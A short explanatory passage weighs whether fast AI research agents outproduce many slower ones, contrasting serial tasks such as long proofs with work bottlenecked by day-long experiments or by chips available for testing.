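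Whether the faster agents would do more research depends on the work. A long proof or a difficult bug may take hundreds of steps that each depend on the last, so 440,000 slow agents can't divide them up. An agent that writes 45 tokens per second would take more than six hours to write a million tokens, while one that writes 1,350 per second would take about 12 minutes. But if each step needs a day-long experiment, the faster agent saves only a few hours over the whole project. Slower agents are better suited to trying many separate ideas, if the developer has enough chips left to test them.
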